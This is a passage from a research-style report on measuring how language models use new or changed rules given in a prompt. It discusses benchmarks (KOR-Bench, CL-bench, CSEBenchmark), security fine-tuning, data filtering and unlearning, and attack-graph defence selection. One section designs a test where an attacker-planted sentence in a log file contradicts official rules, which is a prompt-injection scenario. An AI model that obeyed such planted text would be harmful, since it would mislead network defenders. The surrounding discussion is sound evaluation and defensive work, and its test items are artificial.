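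The prompt should state that the rule is deliberate. For their altered card game, Wu and colleagues wrote, "This is not the original SET game. It has a tweaked rule." A suitable wording for the defence game is "The rules of this exercise are intentional and may differ from normal practice. Follow them as written." All three versions should include the same wording.

Running some conflicting items without the warning shows how many errors come from the model doubting that the evaluator meant the rule. If the warning removes most default errors, the model could follow the rule but distrusted it. Jang and colleagues tried three such warnings on Qwen3-32B, and its score on the altered competition problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, still far below its 72.8% on the originals. Distrust probably explains some of the failures, but the gain is small for a test with 34 problems.

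Giving the model a separate field for comments also helps. A model that chooses *restore* and notes that the rule is unusual has followed the instruction and raised a sensible concern. A model that chooses *isolate* without comment may have missed the rule or rejected it, and a comprehension check can show which.

### False statements that a model should not follow

Following the prompt is right when it sets the rules of an exercise, but can be wrong when it makes a claim about the real world. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for stored knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible falsehood. A changed-rule test that gives credit for following the text would reward the behaviour that caused those errors.

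The evaluator should therefore make clear which statements the model should treat as rules. A test of rule use should present the rule as part of the exercise, as in "In this exercise, isolating a host spreads the infection." Wording such as "Experts now agree that isolating a host spreads infections" is unsuitable because it is a false claim, which a good model should question.

Security tests can include both cases by placing the same sentence in different parts of the prompt. In one condition, it appears among the official rules, and the correct answer is *restore*. In the other, it appears in a log file on the infected host, where an attacker could have written it, and the correct answer is *isolate*. If the official rules in the second condition don't cover isolation, the test measures whether the model follows the log or its prior knowledge. If they include the standard rule, the log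 contradicts it, and the test measures which of the two the model follows. A model that answers *restore* wherever the sentence appears would do well on an ordinary changed-rule test, but an attacker could easily mislead it on a real network.

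## Writing rules the model has not seen

A changed-rule version tests how a model handles one or two unexpected rules in a field it otherwise knows. When a company's internal system is unlike anything in textbooks, knowing ordinary practice helps little, so the evaluator has to test the model on a whole new rule system that its stored knowledge doesn't cover.

### Building a small one

Suppose every host on a network has a number, and an infection spreads between two linked hosts only if their numbers add up to a multiple of 3. Host A is infected and has the number 4. It is linked to B (number 2), C (5) and D (6). Before the infection makes its single move, the defender must add 1 to the number of one host. Which host should the defender choose?

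The sums for B and C are 6 and 9, so without any action the infection would reach both. The only choice that works is adding 1 to A's number, which changes the three sums to 7, 10 and 11, so nothing spreads.

The rules should be complete enough that somebody who has never heard of malware could solve the puzzle from the text alone. A good way to find missing rules is to give a colleague the text without the answers and ask where they had to guess, for example about whether the infection moves once or repeatedly, or whether the defender is allowed to do nothing.

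A program should work out the answers. Here it only has to try all four actions and see which ones stop the infection. The evaluator can then vary the parameters and let the program discard bad items, as happens when the multiple changes and everything else stays the same:

| Sum must be a multiple of | Infection reaches, without action | Actions that stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | B and D | none |
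| 3 | B and C | add 1 to A |
| 4 | nobody | any of the four |
| 5 | D | add 1 to D |

Only the second and fourth rows make usable questions. Someone writing items by hand could easily have published the first, which has no answer.

For their computer-generated C programs, Thimmaiah and colleagues used a generator that picks each statement at random from those that are legal at that point. It becomes less likely to open a new loop or condition as the nesting gets deeper, which keeps the programs from growing too large. Interpreters then ran the programs under the stated rules to get the correct answers.

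The version with 3 has a subtler flaw because its correct answer is the infected host, where most people would act first without reading any rules. A rule can be completely new and still have a guessable answer, so the evaluator should make each host correct about equally often and then run the test without the rules. That run is much stronger evidence of novelty than an author's belief that nobody has written such a rule before, which doesn't account for guessing.

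### KOR-Bench and knowledge orthogonality

*KOR-BENCH* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind. It has 1,250 questions in five categories, with 25 rules per category and ten questions per rule. The *operation* category defines new mathematical symbols, *logic* redefines logical concepts, *cipher* sets out encryption procedures, *puzzle* contains word and number puzzles, and *counterfactual* places the model in a fictional world. Annotators wrote most of the material by modifying existing rules, for example by altering the substitution table of an obscure cipher. They also tested draft questions on language models and revised those that the models always or hardly ever got right.

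Ma and colleagues call the underlying idea *knowledge orthogonality*. A task has it if the answer depends on the rule in the prompt, while background knowledge plays at most a supporting role. In their definition, $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer, $R$ the rule and $K$ the background knowledge from training, not counting common sense. $P$ is the strength of belief that $A$ answers $Q$. The *knowledge impact factor* is

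$$\beta=\frac{P(Q\to A\mid R,K)-P(Q\to A\mid R)}{P(Q\to A\mid R)}$$

$\beta$ measures how much knowledge adds to or takes away from the effect of the rule alone, as a fraction of that effect. Ma and colleagues allow values above −1 and up to a very small positive number, so knowledge can greatly reduce the rule's effect but hardly increase it. The rule must also be self-contained and matter far more than the knowledge, so belief in the answer should be about as strong with the rule alone as with both, and much weaker with the knowledge alone.

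These conditions are not quite consistent. If $\beta$ is close to −1, adding the knowledge to the rule removes most of the belief in the answer, yet the last condition requires that belief to change little. An evaluator should probably require $\beta$ to be near zero and treat items with strong interference as changed-rule items.

One of the operation rules is $a\,\%\,b=a^b+\sqrt{ab}$. Under it, 8 % 2 is 64 + 4 = 68. Programmers know % as the sign for a remainder, which would give 0. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model answers 81% of such questions correctly with the rule and 1% without it. $P(Q\to A\mid R)$ isn't directly observable, because the evaluator can't run the same model without its background knowledge. A reasonable stand-in is the score when a meaningless sign replaces %. If that is 90%, then

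$$\beta\approx\frac{0.81-0.90}{0.90}=-0.10$$

The model scores a tenth lower with the familiar sign. Measured this way, $\beta$ is the knowledge advantage $K_1$ divided by the renamed score $S_{N1}$. The item nearly meets the definition, since the rule raises the score from 1% to 81%. However, changing the sign doesn't remove the model's knowledge of powers and square roots, which is needed to get 68 from the rule.

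These are some of the results, in percent. The last column shows the figures that appear in brackets next to the counterfactual scores in the original table.

| Model | Operation | Logic | Cipher | Puzzle | Counterfactual | Real-life answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 88.8 | 63.2 | 82.8 | 36.8 | 92.8 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 67.2 | 33.2 | 14.8 | 91.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 52.4 | 42.8 | 16.8 | 92.0 | 4.8 |
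| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

The bracketed figure is the share of default errors, which are answers that would be right in real life but are wrong in the fictional world. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 232 of the 250 counterfactual questions correctly, gave the real-life answer to 13 and gave some other wrong answer to 5, so 72% of its errors were default errors.

The share of a model's errors that match the real-life answer is more useful than its overall rate of real-life answers. Ma and colleagues note that a lower rate is better, but the rate can mislead. A model that replied with gibberish would score zero, and the tiny Qwen model gave real-life answers almost three times as often as o1-preview, even though these made up only 17% of its errors.

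The high counterfactual scores may have another explanation. The 25 worlds come from existing anime, films, television series and games, which the models may know from training. A model that has read a lot about a series might answer from memory instead of from the supplied text, and neither column would show this.

Ma and colleagues also ran "only questions" experiments, which left out the rule. Without examples, the models had to rely on prior knowledge and often did badly. With three example questions and answers, they did better, because they could sometimes infer the rule. In the main experiments, chat models got the rule alone, while base models (those not trained as assistants) also got three examples, so a base model's score partly measures inference from examples.

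The models in the table are all from 2024. Later models may have been trained on the published rules and answers, so a later model that scored higher would also need to be tested without the rules in the prompt.

### Games generated from a seed

A fixed list of 1,250 questions eventually stops being new to models. *KORGym* (2025), inspired by KOR-Bench, generates its questions instead. Each of its 51 games has one function that creates a starting position from a number called a seed, another that shows the position to the model, and a third that checks each move and keeps score. The evaluator can adjust the difficulty and run games over many turns. For games that take a single answer, each model plays the positions generated from seeds 1 to 50.

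A new seed changes the position but not the rules. Many of the games are familiar, including Sudoku, Minesweeper, the Tower of Hanoi and Wordle. A model knows how Sudoku works even though it can't have memorised the solution to a fresh puzzle. Testing whether a model can follow new rules requires a generator that varies the rules as well as the positions, for example by changing the multiple in the infection puzzle. Even that is a modest change, because a model that has practised with multiples of 3 has learned most of what it needs for multiples of 5.

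The overall scores also need care. OpenAI's o3-mini came first among the text models with 82%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79% and o1 with 73%, but these aren't success rates. For each game, KORGym rescales a model's score $S'$ to

$$\widetilde{S}=\frac{S'-a}{b-a}$$

where $a$ is the lowest score of any tested model and $b$ the highest. (It first takes logarithms in games whose scores can exceed 1.) If the worst model solves 40% of mazes and the best solves 60%, they score 0 and 1. This works for ranking models, but adding one very weak model can raise everyone else's score. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model follows the rules needs the raw success rate.

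### CL-bench

The rules in KOR-Bench are short, averaging about 50 characters for an operation and 4,600 for a fictional world. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from material closer in length to a manual, with inputs that average about 10,400 tokens and reach 65,000. Experts wrote its 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 *rubrics*, which are yes-or-no requirements for an answer. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of work.

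The experts invented new material (the laws and court cases of a fictional country, or a new programming language), modified something real (a historical event or a scientific definition), or used recent and very specialised sources. Each type tests something different. Invented laws are new rules, an altered definition is a changed rule that conflicts with memory, and an obscure manual is new only if the model has not seen it. Reporting results separately for the three types would therefore be more informative than the overall score.

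In one task, the context is the documentation for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to call a nonexistent function to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the function, but its alternative left out a mandatory request for airspace clearance, as well as the drone and destination the user had named. The answer failed the task because it met only two of the four rubrics, and a solution must meet all of them.

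Ten models solved 17.2% of tasks on average at the benchmark's release in February 2026. The results below are averages over three runs. The error columns show the percentage of failed answers with each type of error, and they add up to more than 100% because an answer can have several errors.

| Model | Tasks solved | Context ignored | Context misused | Format error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 35.3 |
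| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 38.4 |

All four models have since had successors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, charts results from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

All-or-nothing scoring may understate how much the models learned. The average task has about 17 rubrics, and a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would solve only 24% of such tasks. GPT-5.1, which solved 23.7%, probably met fewer than 92% of its rubrics because real errors tend to cluster, but it could still have learned most of what the contexts contained. KOR-Bench measured the same effect directly. When a prompt contained one rule and up to ten questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 42.3% of the individual questions right but got every question right in only 23.4% of prompts.

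By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.1's score of 0.9% without the contexts is weaker evidence that the tasks depend on them than Dou and colleagues take it to be. A model that could meet three-quarters of the rubrics from general knowledge would solve 0.8% of tasks with 17 rubrics, if each rubric is again treated as independent. The true share is probably much lower, since nobody can guess the case law of an invented country. But the solve rate alone can't show this, so a no-rules run should always report partial credit.

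The error types also don't show how much stored knowledge interfered. "Context ignored" means that an answer overlooked something in the material, whether or not the model substituted a remembered fact. Only wrong answers that match a known default would show interference from stored knowledge.

Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to grade the answers, including its own. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max agreed with its judgments more than 90% of the time, and people who checked the grading of 100 answers also found it over 90% accurate. Those rates are respectable for written answers, but tasks whose results a program can check don't need a model as the grader.

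Rules missing from the contexts are unlikely to explain many of the failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) looked for the source of 17,502 of the benchmark's specification items in the task or context. It found a source for 95.5% of them and judged 0.4% impossible to derive (the remaining snippets were too short to judge). The same study tried twelve methods for retrieving, reorganising or double-checking the material, and they improved little on giving the model the whole context.

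Most models also did worse with long contexts, solving roughly 25 to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens but only 5 to 10% with contexts over 32,000. Tasks with longer contexts may also be harder, which could explain part of the drop. An evaluator mainly interested in new rules should keep them short and test length separately by adding irrelevant text.

*CL-bench Life* (2026) applies the approach to everyday material such as messages and scattered notes. Its new content is mostly facts, and the rules of ordinary life still apply, so it is a weaker test of learning new rules. *CLBench-V* extends the approach to images and scores three abilities separately: finding evidence in the context, applying new information, and learning new knowledge. Of the six models tested, the one that was best at finding evidence and learning new knowledge was not the best at applying new information,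 which is a good reason to test these abilities separately.

### Unfamiliar languages and private libraries

Programming languages are convenient for this kind of test because the documentation supplies the rules and running the code checks the answer. The evaluator can use an existing language instead of inventing one, but needs to confirm that models have hardly seen it.

Results for Form, a language for symbolic calculation, depended heavily on the questions. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), no model wrote a valid program without documentation for any task in two sets of 100 and 44. On a third set of 32 self-contained problems, GLM-5.3 solved 46.9% without documentation and DeepSeek-V4 Flash 37.5%. A stricter check using Form itself confirmed these successes.

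The paper attributes the contrast to the type of task, since the third set is closer to general symbolic programming and the other two depend on idioms specific to Form. It also concludes that Form hardly appears in training data, but this is hard to reconcile with the third set, because a model has to know some Form to write working programs in it. Novelty is best judged separately for each question and model, because a model that scores zero on one set of questions without the rules may still know other parts of the language.

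Dates are another imperfect guide to what a model has seen. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tests models on the young languages Gleam and MoonBit and notes that recent models may have seen these languages in training but not their latest features. For example, MoonBit introduced "virtual packages" on 16 May 2025. A question about that feature should be new to any model whose training data ended earlier, but developers don't always publish when the training data ended.

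A private code library is often the most realistic choice for a company. The model will have to use its functions and follow its conventions in practice, and outsiders can't have published solutions. *KOCO-BENCH* (2026) offers a similar test with real software frameworks from six emerging fields. It pairs 11 frameworks, which the model has to learn, with 25 projects built on them. Each function the model has to write is checked by 8.6 automatic tests on average. The frameworks average more than 76,000 lines of code per field, so the model also has to find the relevant parts.

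Private code can still be guessable. Most programmers could use a function called *retry_with_delay* without documentation, so a test on a private library needs a version with the names changed as well as a run without the rules.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the model may experiment. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) presents an agent that learns the programming language Cangjie by exploring its documentation and running code, and reports that it did significantly better than further training or simple document retrieval. Because such an agent can learn rules from error messages, its score is a good measure of how well it would pick up a new language at work but a poor measure of how well it follows written rules. To measure how well a model follows written rules, the evaluator should put the relevant documentation in the prompt and run the code only after the model has finished.

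### What a success or a failure means

New rules always consist of known parts. One KOR-Bench rule defines $a \star b$ as $\int_a^b 2x\,dx$. The symbol is new, but the model still needs to know how to integrate. A CL-bench task gives the positions of an electron in a magnetic field over time and asks for the angle at which it entered. Solving it means applying standard physics to new measurements. GPT-5.2 calculated the angle correctly, as 27.0 degrees, but failed the task because it left out parts of the required explanation. A correct answer on tasks like these shows that a model can combine new information with what it already knows. Few users would want it to work without that knowledge, and a correct answer doesn't show that it could.

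A low score is more ambiguous. Ma and colleagues took five cipher rules that caused many errors and led models through them one step at a time. The models made few mistakes when encoding and dividing up the text, but failed nearly every time they had to rotate a grid or fill it in and read it out under certain conditions. The spatial work evidently made these ciphers hard, and it would also be hard in a well-known cipher. Someone who saw only the low scores might have concluded that models can't learn new rules.

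To separate the two, the evaluator needs a familiar version of the task that is equally difficult, a precaution Gu and colleagues also took with their parallel worlds. Programming makes this fairly easy, because the same task can be set in several languages. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* uses two well-known collections of coding tasks that are available in 24 languages. If a model solves a problem in Python but not in Gleam, even with the Gleam documentation, the algorithm wasn't the obstacle. However, the gap between the two scores may be too large, because the model could have memorised popular Python solutions. Writing new problems for both languages avoids this.

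It is harder to find a familiar version of the infection puzzle, because no ordinary network spreads malware by adding numbers. The closest version would list the open links and say which ones each action closes. This keeps the network and the correct answer but removes the arithmetic, so the evaluator should test arithmetic separately with questions such as whether 9 is a multiple of 3. If a model passes both tests but fails the puzzle, it probably has trouble using the new rule to reach a decision. In general, making the rules stranger makes it harder to write a familiar version that closely resembles the original.

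### After the rules become public

Publishing a benchmark lets others check it, but also puts its rules on the internet, where they can enter the training data of later models. Those models would then have learned the rules before seeing them in the prompt. A public generator doesn't solve this problem, because developers can train on the positions it generates. KORGym even supplies rewards for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so a developer can keep training a model on new positions until it has learned the games well.

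The evaluator should choose some complete rule systems at random before publishing the rest, and keep them private along with their generators. An evaluator who withholds only new questions about published rules would not detect a model that has already learned those rules.

Suppose an older model, trained before publication, scores 55% on the public half and 54% on the private half, and a newer one scores 78% and 61%. The older model's scores suggest that the halves are about equally difficult. The newer model has improved by 7 points on rules it can't have seen, while most of its 23-point gain on the public half probably comes from exposure to the published material. The reliability of this comparison depends on the number of rules in each half, not just the number of questions, because a model's answers to questions about the same rule tend to be right or wrong together. Repeated testing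 also makes the hidden rules less private, because each test on a provider's servers sends them to the company that may train the next model. Evaluators can reduce this risk by getting the provider to agree not to keep or train on the prompts, and by retiring rule systems after a few rounds of testing.

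## Measuring or changing what the model knows

The designs so far keep the model fixed and change the prompt. An evaluator can also keep the prompt fixed and compare cases where the model's stored knowledge differs, either between items or between models.

### Quizzing the model on each item's facts

Suppose a longer version of the defence game includes a log of an outside connection to port 3389 on one host. The prompt explains the actions but not the ports, so interpreting the log requires knowing that port 3389 normally carries Remote Desktop, a service for controlling a Windows machine remotely. In a separate conversation, the evaluator asks the model which service uses that port. After asking a similar question about the facts each item requires, the evaluator can compare the model's performance on items where it answered correctly with its performance on the rest.

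Suppose the model solves 78% of the items whose facts it knows and 52% of the items whose facts it doesn't (made-up figures). The missing facts probably don't explain all 26 points, because obscure facts tend to turn up in harder items. The evaluator can control for this by writing items in pairs that share the same network and log, where one item uses port 3389 and the other uses 5985, a less familiar port for remote management. The evaluator can also add the missing facts to the prompt. If this raises the score from 52% to 74%, while equally long facts about irrelevant ports raise it only to 53%, the missing facts explain most of the gap.

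Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, built a quiz detailed enough for this kind of matching. Their CSEBenchmark divides what a security expert should know into 345 knowledge points, taken from three public career guides. GPT-4-Turbo wrote its 11,050 multiple-choice questions from source material, and people then checked them. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all 20 runs, five for each of four orders of the options. GPT-4o scored highest, at 85.4% overall, with 94.9% on facts to memorise and 81.8% on procedures, such as using a particular tool.

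The scores on individual points are more useful here than the total, since 12 of the 345 points supply 43% of the questions. Models also have different gaps. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered every question about the network tool tcpdump correctly, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did poorly on them. If the small model also did better than the large one on tasks that require tcpdump, and only on those, greater general ability couldn't explain the difference.

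### What "up to 84%" means

Wang and colleagues report that filling gaps in what the models knew corrected up to 84% of the models' earlier errors. They ran four models on three existing security tests, then reran only the items each model got wrong, with five question-and-answer pairs from CSEBenchmark added to the prompt. The pairs came from knowledge points on which the model had scored below 90%.

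The 84% belongs to Llama-3.1-8B on VuldetectBench, a test of finding vulnerabilities in code. It made 373 errors on the first run, and 59 of those items were still wrong on the second:

$$\frac{373-59}{373}\approx 84\%$$

This is the best of twelve results. The next best was 78%, for an even smaller Llama model on the same test, and the other ten ranged from 8 to 31%.

The rerun covered only the items that the model had answered incorrectly, so the figure isn't a gain in accuracy. If all the correct answers had stayed correct, accuracy on the 1,000 items would have risen from 62.7% to 94.1%. But the added text may just have made the model more likely to report a vulnerability, so that it found more real ones but also raised more false alarms. Rerunning only the errors can't detect new mistakes on the other items.

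Wang and colleagues also don't report rerunning the cases the model got wrong, either unchanged or with irrelevant pairs, so some of the corrections could be due to ordinary variation or a longer prompt. In one of their examples, a pair about null pointers in Go helped a model find a null pointer error in C++. The pair looks more like a hint about what to search for than a fact the model was missing.

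### Why a quiz is a weak proxy

Multiple-choice questions can give a model credit for knowledge it doesn't have. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined WMDP-Bio, a public quiz on biology relevant to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%. Three language models that saw the options but not the questions scored between 50 and 55%, and all three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions.

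Even a genuine success on a multiple-choice question may show only that the model can recognise the right answer. An agent has to think of tcpdump without being shown it, write the command and interpret the output. Choosing the correct command from four options tests little of this.

Bhusal and colleagues gave part of their SECURE benchmark to seven doctoral students and seven security professionals. The students averaged 77.3% and the professionals 72.2%. The groups were tiny, and the students' higher average probably doesn't mean they would be better at defending a power plant.

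Strict scoring, such as CL-bench's all-or-nothing rubrics, has the opposite problem. A model that answers correctly 95% of the time would get all 20 runs right on only 36% of questions, if the runs were independent. On CSEBenchmark, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.6%, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, scored 84.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that too much reasoning can distort recall. However, V3's score used the best result from three prompt styles for each question, while R1 was tested with only one, which could explain some of the difference.

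For the defence game, it would be better to ask short open questions, repeat each a few times and report how often the answer was right. The evaluator should also ask a question that applies the fact, such as what an intruder could do after connecting to port 3389.

### Comparing a general model with a security-trained one

Further training on security text changes knowledge on a much larger scale. The networking company Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B by further training Llama-3.1-8B on 8 billion tokens of security text. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Meta's own assistant version of Llama with two assistants built on Foundation-Sec-8B, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. The scores are percentages.

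| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching vulnerabilities to types of weakness | 53.1 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| The same task with newer vulnerabilities | 47.3 | 61.6 | 70.4 |
| CyberMetric-2000 (security quiz) | 85.1 | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| SecBench (security quiz) | 74.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 47.9 | 43.6 | 43.3 |
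| AlpacaEval 2 (how often a judge prefers its answers) | 25.4 | 33.1 | 62.6 |

After the security training, scores on the two broad quizzes didn't rise, but the score for matching vulnerabilities to weaknesses rose by 17.3 points. The model may have learned that particular task rather than more about security in general, or the quizzes may cover mostly material that Llama already knew.

The two Foundation-Sec assistants were trained on the same 8 billion tokens, so the differences between them come from later training. The reasoning version was trained on about two million examples of reasoning, over a quarter of them on security, and then with reinforcement learning. Its score also rose sharply on AlpacaEval 2, which is unrelated to security, so the later training changed much more than its performance on security tasks. Comparing Llama directly with the reasoning version would mix the effect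 of the security text with the effects of practice at reasoning and at answering security questions.

Training can also affect whether a model follows the required format. DeepHat-V1-7B, another security model, scored 4.5 out of 100 at predicting the severity of vulnerabilities, compared with 81.1 for Llama. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepHat often failed to put its answer on the last line as instructed, which made many of its answers invalid. An evaluator who saw only the scores might think the model knew almost nothing about severity.

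Training a model further on a domain may make it worse at using the prompt, which is the most worrying side effect for this report's question. Bhusal and colleagues trained Llama3-8B further on text about industrial control systems. Its scores on two recall quizzes rose from 82.1% to 84% and from 83.9% to 85%. On questions about a vulnerability whose official record was in the prompt, its score fell from 82.8% to 76%. The model seems to have gained a little knowledge and lost some ability to use information in the prompt, although they also trained it at reduced numerical precision, which may have caused some of the drop.

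A newer pair has better safeguards against leaked test questions. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) adapted two of Alibaba's Qwen models to security. Average accuracy on security tests rose by 13.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 32-billion one. Before training, they removed vulnerability records that appeared in some of the tests. They also excluded multiple-choice formats from their synthetic data and removed any text that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a test. These steps make memorised answers a less likely explanation for the gain. But the models also went through general instruction training and a final stage that taught them which answers people prefer, so the gain doesn't measure security knowledge alone.

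The renamed version of the defence game can help separate the two. Suppose the general model scores 60% with familiar names and 50% with nonsense names, and the security-trained model scores 75% and 62%. The knowledge advantage grows from 10 points to 13. Of the 15 points gained with familiar names, 12 are also gained with nonsense names. Those 12 points could come from better reasoning, better format-following or general ideas about how infections spread, but not from knowing what "isolate" usually means.

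An evaluator who can train models should also give a second copy of the general model the same amount of further training, but on text from another field, and then the same instruction training. The difference between the two copies is a much cleaner estimate of what the security text added.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

The cleanest comparison is between models trained from scratch with and without certain data. O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison for the biology covered by WMDP-Bio, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the strongly filtered model, they discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weakly filtered model had the same filtering in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program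 reviewed the flagged documents and kept some of them.

The multiple-choice scores below leave out the 405 questions that models could answer from the options alone. In the completion test, the evaluator presents each option to the model separately, measures the probability the model assigns to it as an answer, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

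| Training data | Multiple choice | Completion | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored at about chance on the completion test but 9 to 10 points above chance on multiple choice. Their general scores hardly dropped. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, though knowing ordinary biology could also help a model rule out options. To check whether the filtered models were just less used to the format, they trained an unfiltered and a weakly filtered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

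They also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This supports the claim that a model can use information missing from its training, at least for fairly easy tasks. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so they tested whether the model could find an answer in a passage. Working out a ten-step defence from unfamiliar rules is much harder, and a filtered model might do worse at it than one that already knows the field.

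The same pair of models would be difficult to build for network defence. Biology has terms such as "phlebovirus" that rarely appear elsewhere, whereas network defence uses everyday words such as "isolate", "patch" and "restore". A word list that caught most writing on defence would probably also remove a lot of general computing text, so the filtered model would lack more than security knowledge.

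### Unlearning may only hide the knowledge

*Unlearning* methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which avoids the expense of training a new one from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called Circuit-Breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of text on the unwanted subject while leaving its processing of other text unchanged. On the ordinary quiz, it worked about as well as filtering.

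They then trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the biology being tested. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but the Circuit-Breaking models quickly began to answer the biology questions again. Since the new text didn't contain the answers, the knowledge must still have been in those models. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of training on the withheld subject.

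A second drawback of Circuit-Breaking for an evaluator is that it impaired the models' use of biological information even when the answer was in the prompt. This is desirable in a safeguard, but if a model that has "forgotten" security does badly with the full rules in its prompt, the evaluator can't tell whether it needed the stored knowledge or can no longer understand text about the subject.

Teaching models false facts worked no better. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology documents that had been rewritten to be incorrect, and this often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The false documents may have taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

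### Splitting items at the training cutoff

The evaluator can also compare a model's results on items from before and after its training cutoff. For SECURE, Bhusal and colleagues used only items from after the cutoff. These items were about vulnerabilities published in 2024, and the researchers checked that the training data of all seven models ended earlier.

Such a split rules out memory of the particular item, provided the model has no search tool, but the model keeps the rest of its knowledge. A new flaw that lets an attacker insert a script into a web page is still cross-site scripting, and a model can classify it from thousands of older examples. Similarly, one SECURE statement is that exploiting a certain new vulnerability requires user action. A model that knows how often this is true of similar flaws can do better than chance without having heard of this one.

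New items may also be harder or easier than old ones. As with the public and private rule systems, the evaluator can check this with a second model, one that has seen either all of the items or none. If $A$ is the model under test and $B$ the comparison model, the extra loss on new items is

$$L=(S^{A}_{\text{old}}-S^{A}_{\text{new}})-(S^{B}_{\text{old}}-S^{B}_{\text{new}})$$

The two vulnerability-matching tests in the Foundation-Sec table are a rough example. The older test uses vulnerabilities from 2024, and the newer one uses entries from 2024 and 2025. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, so both sets were new to it. Its score still fell by 5.8 points on the newer set, which is therefore probably harder in general. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct fell by 8.8 points, 3.0 more than Llama, but it was still 14.3 points ahead on the newer items. Most of its advantage therefore doesn't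 depend on having trained on the older ones. The split isn't clean, because the newer test also draws on a second database and Cisco's security text is proprietary.

### What an evaluator can do with only an API

Someone who can only send prompts to a model through an API can quiz it, supply missing facts, and compare items from before and after the training cutoff. The comparison also requires the provider to publish the cutoff date and let users turn off search. Quizzing costs relatively little. Wang and colleagues spent about $2,140 and used a single graphics processor for just over a week to test twelve models on all of CSEBenchmark, whereas an evaluation needs to quiz a model only on the facts its own items use.

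An evaluator can compare a model with its security-trained version if the provider offers both, but has to rely on the provider's account of what else changed. Filtering requires control over the original training, and unlearning requires access to the model's parameters. An evaluator with suitable hardware can download Foundation-Sec and the filtered biology models and run these comparisons on them. But these models are small, and how much one of them gains from stored knowledge may be a poor guide to how much a leading commercial model relies on its own.

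## A worked security case: choosing defences on an attack graph

In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) used several of these designs to test whether language models choose a network's defences by working out the attacker's possible routes or by picking measures that security writing usually recommends. They withheld information, renamed the defences and attached misleading labels to the models' answers.

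### The task and the risk formula

An *attack graph* is a diagram whose points are states an attacker can reach, such as having taken over a workstation, and whose links are the steps between them. Each step has *controls*, or defensive measures, that make it harder. Controls cost money and disrupt operations, so the model has to choose a set of them, called a portfolio, that stays within one budget for money and another for disruption.

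The goal is to minimise the attacker's chance of success on the path that suits the attacker best. For a portfolio $s$, the risk is

$$R(s)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \prod_{e\in\pi}p_e(s)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all paths from the start to the target, and $p_e(s)$ is the chance that the attacker completes step $e$. The product of these chances along a path is the attacker's chance of completing the whole path, and the maximum is that chance for the worst path for the defender. Malacaria and Zhang set $p_e$ to 1 for a step without any chosen control. Each chosen control that applies to a step multiplies its chance by a number below 1, with smaller numbers for stronger controls.

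In a made-up example, an attacker can reach a database by logging in with a stolen password or by breaking into an old web server. Both paths end with the same step, copying the data. The budget allows only one of two controls. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, multiplies the password step's chance of success by 0.2. A lesser-known control, a cap on how many records an account can read, multiplies the copying step's chance of success by 0.6.

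| Chosen control | Password path | Web server path | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.0 |
| MFA | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.0 |
| Record cap | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

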